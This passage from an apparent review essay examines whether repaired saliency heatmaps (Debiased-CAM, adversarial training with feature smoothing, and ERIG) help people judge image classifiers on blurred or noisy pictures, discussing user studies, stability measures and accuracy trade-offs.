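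The objection matters most when the network's answer is wrong, but the user studies left this case out. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures whose sharp versions both networks classified correctly. For the blurred versions, they showed the heatmap for the correct label, even where the network may have predicted something else. The camera's label also appears to have been correct in every trial, so a participant who always agreed with it would have made no errors.

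A made-up example shows what such a study can miss. A network labels 100 blurred pictures, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. A reader can't recognise the objects well enough to judge the labels directly, so she accepts a label if the heatmap lies on the main object and rejects it otherwise.

| | Unrepaired heatmaps | Repaired heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with the heatmap on the object, out of 80 | 60 | 78 |
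| Wrong labels with the heatmap on the object, out of 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Right decisions by the reader, out of 100 | 75 | 81 |
| Wrong labels that she rejects, out of 20 | 15 | 3 |

Repairing the heatmaps raises her share of right decisions from 75% to 81%, but she catches only 3 of the 20 errors, down from 15. A study that uses only correct labels would show her right decisions rising from 60 out of 80 to 78, but would miss the drop in errors caught.

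It is an open question whether repaired heatmaps behave this way on wrong labels. Debiased-CAM is trained only on the heatmap of the correct class, so the network gets no training signal for where the heatmap of a wrong class should lie. Zhang and colleagues warn of a related abuse, in which someone retrains an unfair model's explanations to make the model look fair.

### Do readers notice errors?

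Studies with ordinary pictures give some idea of how people use heatmaps to judge a model. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), participants predicted how a classifier would label ImageNet pictures. Heatmaps made their predictions more accurate when the classifier was wrong and less accurate when it was right. People with heatmaps were less inclined to assume that the classifier would give the correct label.

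The heatmaps had thus made people more sceptical in general, rather than better at telling good answers from bad. That scepticism was still useful when the model was wrong, and a heatmap trained to highlight the object could well remove it.

People may also fail to react to a bad heatmap. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) measured trust by how close people's guesses, in years, came to a model's prediction. Misleading and even random heatmaps did not significantly reduce this trust. People rated the random heatmaps only slightly lower than the good ones, 4.71 against 5.37 out of 7, although the random ones contained no information about the model. The trust estimates were imprecise, though, and random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the model's.

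Results in the wider literature are similarly mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, reports that heatmaps often raised people's stated trust without improving their joint performance with the AI. In some studies heatmaps had no effect on accuracy, and in others they raised it for some pictures and lowered it for others. The halved error rate under weak blur is at the favourable end of this range, which is another reason to repeat that study on a larger scale.

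*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies a more useful standard than trust to heatmaps for medical images. A deployed system needs a signal that a particular prediction is probably wrong, and that signal must be available without the correct label. The paper examines whether heatmaps detect such errors better than the model's own confidence does, which it says no earlier study had tested on a real move between hospitals. It also cites a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

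The same standard would suit blurred photographs. A test could mix correct and wrong labels and compare four groups of readers. The first group would see no heatmap, the second the model's confidence, the third an unrepaired heatmap, and the fourth a repaired one.

Researchers running such a study would still need to know what the model used. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) solves this for time series with a simulated AI that classifies each curve from a known stretch of time. The heatmap overlaps that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and participants have to predict the AI's answers. With a simulated classifier for blurred pictures, researchers could distinguish correct heatmaps from those that only look right.

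### Adversarial training and smoother features

Debiased-CAM gives the network a heatmap to copy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand the worst tiny change to each picture, affects heatmaps indirectly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explain why it might help with a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$. If $\phi(x)$ is its gradient heatmap, then for two pictures $x$ and $x'$

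$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends. A small change to the picture can alter the gradient a lot only if the function bends sharply or the weights are large. Adversarial training discourages sudden changes in the output near each training picture, so it should make the function bend less sharply and keep the gradient steadier. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so experiments are needed to test whether this holds for them.

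Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of a network on each of three datasets: pictures of clothing (FMNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, the ten ImageNet classes that Zhang and colleagues also used. One version had ordinary training and one had adversarial training. The third combined adversarial training with a smoothing block near the start of the network, which turns a stack of feature maps $A$ into

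$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$G_\sigma$ blurs each feature map slightly, the convolution combines the blurred maps, and the block adds the result to the originals. This should dampen the fine fluctuations that make gradients noisy.

They added Gaussian noise to pictures and kept only cases where the prediction stayed the same. By structural similarity, adversarial training made the heatmaps steadier on all three datasets, and smoothing made them steadier still. The second measure, relative output stability, gave the opposite result for adversarial training. It divides the relative change in the heatmap by the change in the network's class scores $z$ and takes the worst case:

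$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\big\|(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\varepsilon\big)}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and lower values are better. These are the ImageNette results:

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| ROS, plain gradients | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
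| ROS, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| ROAD score, plain gradients (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ROAD score, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the output barely does. The ratio of heatmap change to score change can also rise for a harmless reason. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's heatmap by 0.4 and its scores by 0.2, a ratio of 2. If the same noise changes an adversarially trained network's heatmap by 0.3 and its scores by 0.1, the ratio is 3. The second network looks worse by this measure even though its heatmap changes less, because its scores change only half as much. Reporting the two changes separately would show which case applies.

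Smoothing is also only a partial remedy. In the main results, the smoothed network had a worse ROS than the ordinary one in all six combinations of dataset and heatmap method. (Another table lists the smoothed network's ROS for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 as 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would make it slightly better than the ordinary network's.) On ImageNette, replacing the Gaussian filter with a plain average or a median improved ROS, bringing it below the ordinary network's.

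The ROAD scores suggest that the steadier heatmaps are about as faithful as before, at least on clean pictures. The jump from 0.13 to 0.19 for plain gradients calls for some caution, because blurring a finished heatmap usually improves its ROAD score without adding information about the model, and smoothing the features may have a similar effect.

The loss of accuracy is easier to see. The ordinary network misclassifies fewer than 4% of clean ImageNette pictures, while the smoothed one misclassifies a third. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy under common corruptions, as it did in the 2020 comparison on ImageNet-C.

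People still preferred the new heatmaps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students who had worked in computer vision uncorrupted pictures from FMNIST and CIFAR-10, with plain gradient maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 for the smoothed one. Yet the ordinary network is about ten points more accurate than the other two on both datasets. The students did not know which network made which heatmap, so they trusted the less accurate networks more because their heatmaps looked cleaner.

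### Which heatmaps benefit?

Adversarial training doesn't improve every kind of heatmap. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks. For each of five network designs, they made heatmaps for 2,000 clean photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained version classified correctly. They checked how well the heatmaps located the labelled object.

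Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method located the object significantly better in the adversarially trained networks. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM showed no significant difference, and neither did methods such as LIME that cover parts of the picture. Grad-CAM users therefore have little reason to accept a less accurate network to get better heatmaps. Locating the object is also a test of plausibility, so even the gradient methods' improvement may not mean that their heatmaps are more faithful.

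The deletion and insertion tests are both meant to measure faithfulness, but the adversarially trained networks always scored better on deletion and the ordinary ones always scored better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 assigned its predictions an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. A lower starting probability reduces the area under both tests' curves, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88.

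AdvProp, a milder form of adversarial training, uses both ordinary and adversarial pictures. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified 77% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76% after ordinary training and 56% after purely adversarial training. Its heatmaps located objects better than the ordinary network's, but less well than those of the purely adversarially trained network.

### A steadier form of Integrated Gradients

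A different approach leaves the network alone and changes how the heatmap is computed. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method called ERIG. Like Integrated Gradients, it moves in small steps from a black picture to the real one. At step $k$ the network's output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$, and ERIG divides this change among the pixels:

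$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_{k} \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}\;\delta f^{(k)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at that step. The fraction is a softmax, so the shares add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how even they are. The formula gives the most even shares that still put enough weight on pixels with large gradients.

If two pixels have gradients of 2 and 1, an earlier method, IDGI, divides the change in proportion to the squared gradients, giving them 80% and 20%. ERIG with $\tau = 3$ gives them 73% and 27%. If a little noise raises the second gradient to 2, both methods give the pixels equal shares, so the first pixel loses 30 percentage points under IDGI and 23 under ERIG. With $\tau = 30$, ERIG's shares start at 52% and 48%, so the noise hardly changes them, but the heatmap barely separates the two pixels even without noise.

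Myana and colleagues prove that the instability from changing shares has an upper bound proportional to $1/(2\tau)$, so the bound shrinks as the temperature $\tau$ rises. But a very high temperature would give every pixel the same score, making the heatmap stable but useless. They chose $\tau = 3$ because, in their experiments, the heatmaps located objects best and scored best on faithfulness tests at about that value.

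The stability test used 100 ImageNet photographs, each with 50 samples of uniform random noise of up to 0.1 per value. Measured by the plain distance between heatmaps, ERIG was 31 to 200 times as stable as the next-best method, depending on the network. When that distance was divided by the size of the heatmap, ERIG was only 1.4 to 13 times as stable.

The second comparison is fairer, because spreading the same total over more pixels shrinks the distances between heatmaps. A heatmap with a total of 1 on a single pixel has a length of 1, while one with the same total spread evenly over 10,000 pixels has a length of 0.01, so changes to the second tend to look tiny. ERIG also still did better under an attack that used noise chosen to disturb the heatmap as much as possible without changing the prediction.

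ERIG did about as well as the best older methods on three faithfulness tests, leading by 0.44% on average. These tests use only how a heatmap ranks the pixels, so they don't measure whether it separates important pixels clearly or only slightly. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee faithfulness.

### How much of this covers common corruptions?

Of these methods, only Debiased-CAM was tested with pictures that resemble everyday damage and with people who had to read the results:

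| Method | What it changes | Damage used to test the heatmaps | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased-CAM | The network | Gaussian blur, colour shifts, day turning to night | Two studies with blurred pictures |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | The network | Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged | Ratings of clean pictures |
| Adversarial training in the 12-network comparison | The network | None | None |
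| ERIG | The heatmap formula | Small random noise and adversarial changes | None |

The noise in the ERIG tests is mild. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise of up to 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, below the 0.08 of ImageNet-C's weakest Gaussian noise. Fog, snow and strong blur change a picture far more and can change what the network relies on. In those cases, a formula that suppresses small fluctuations in the gradients may have little effect.
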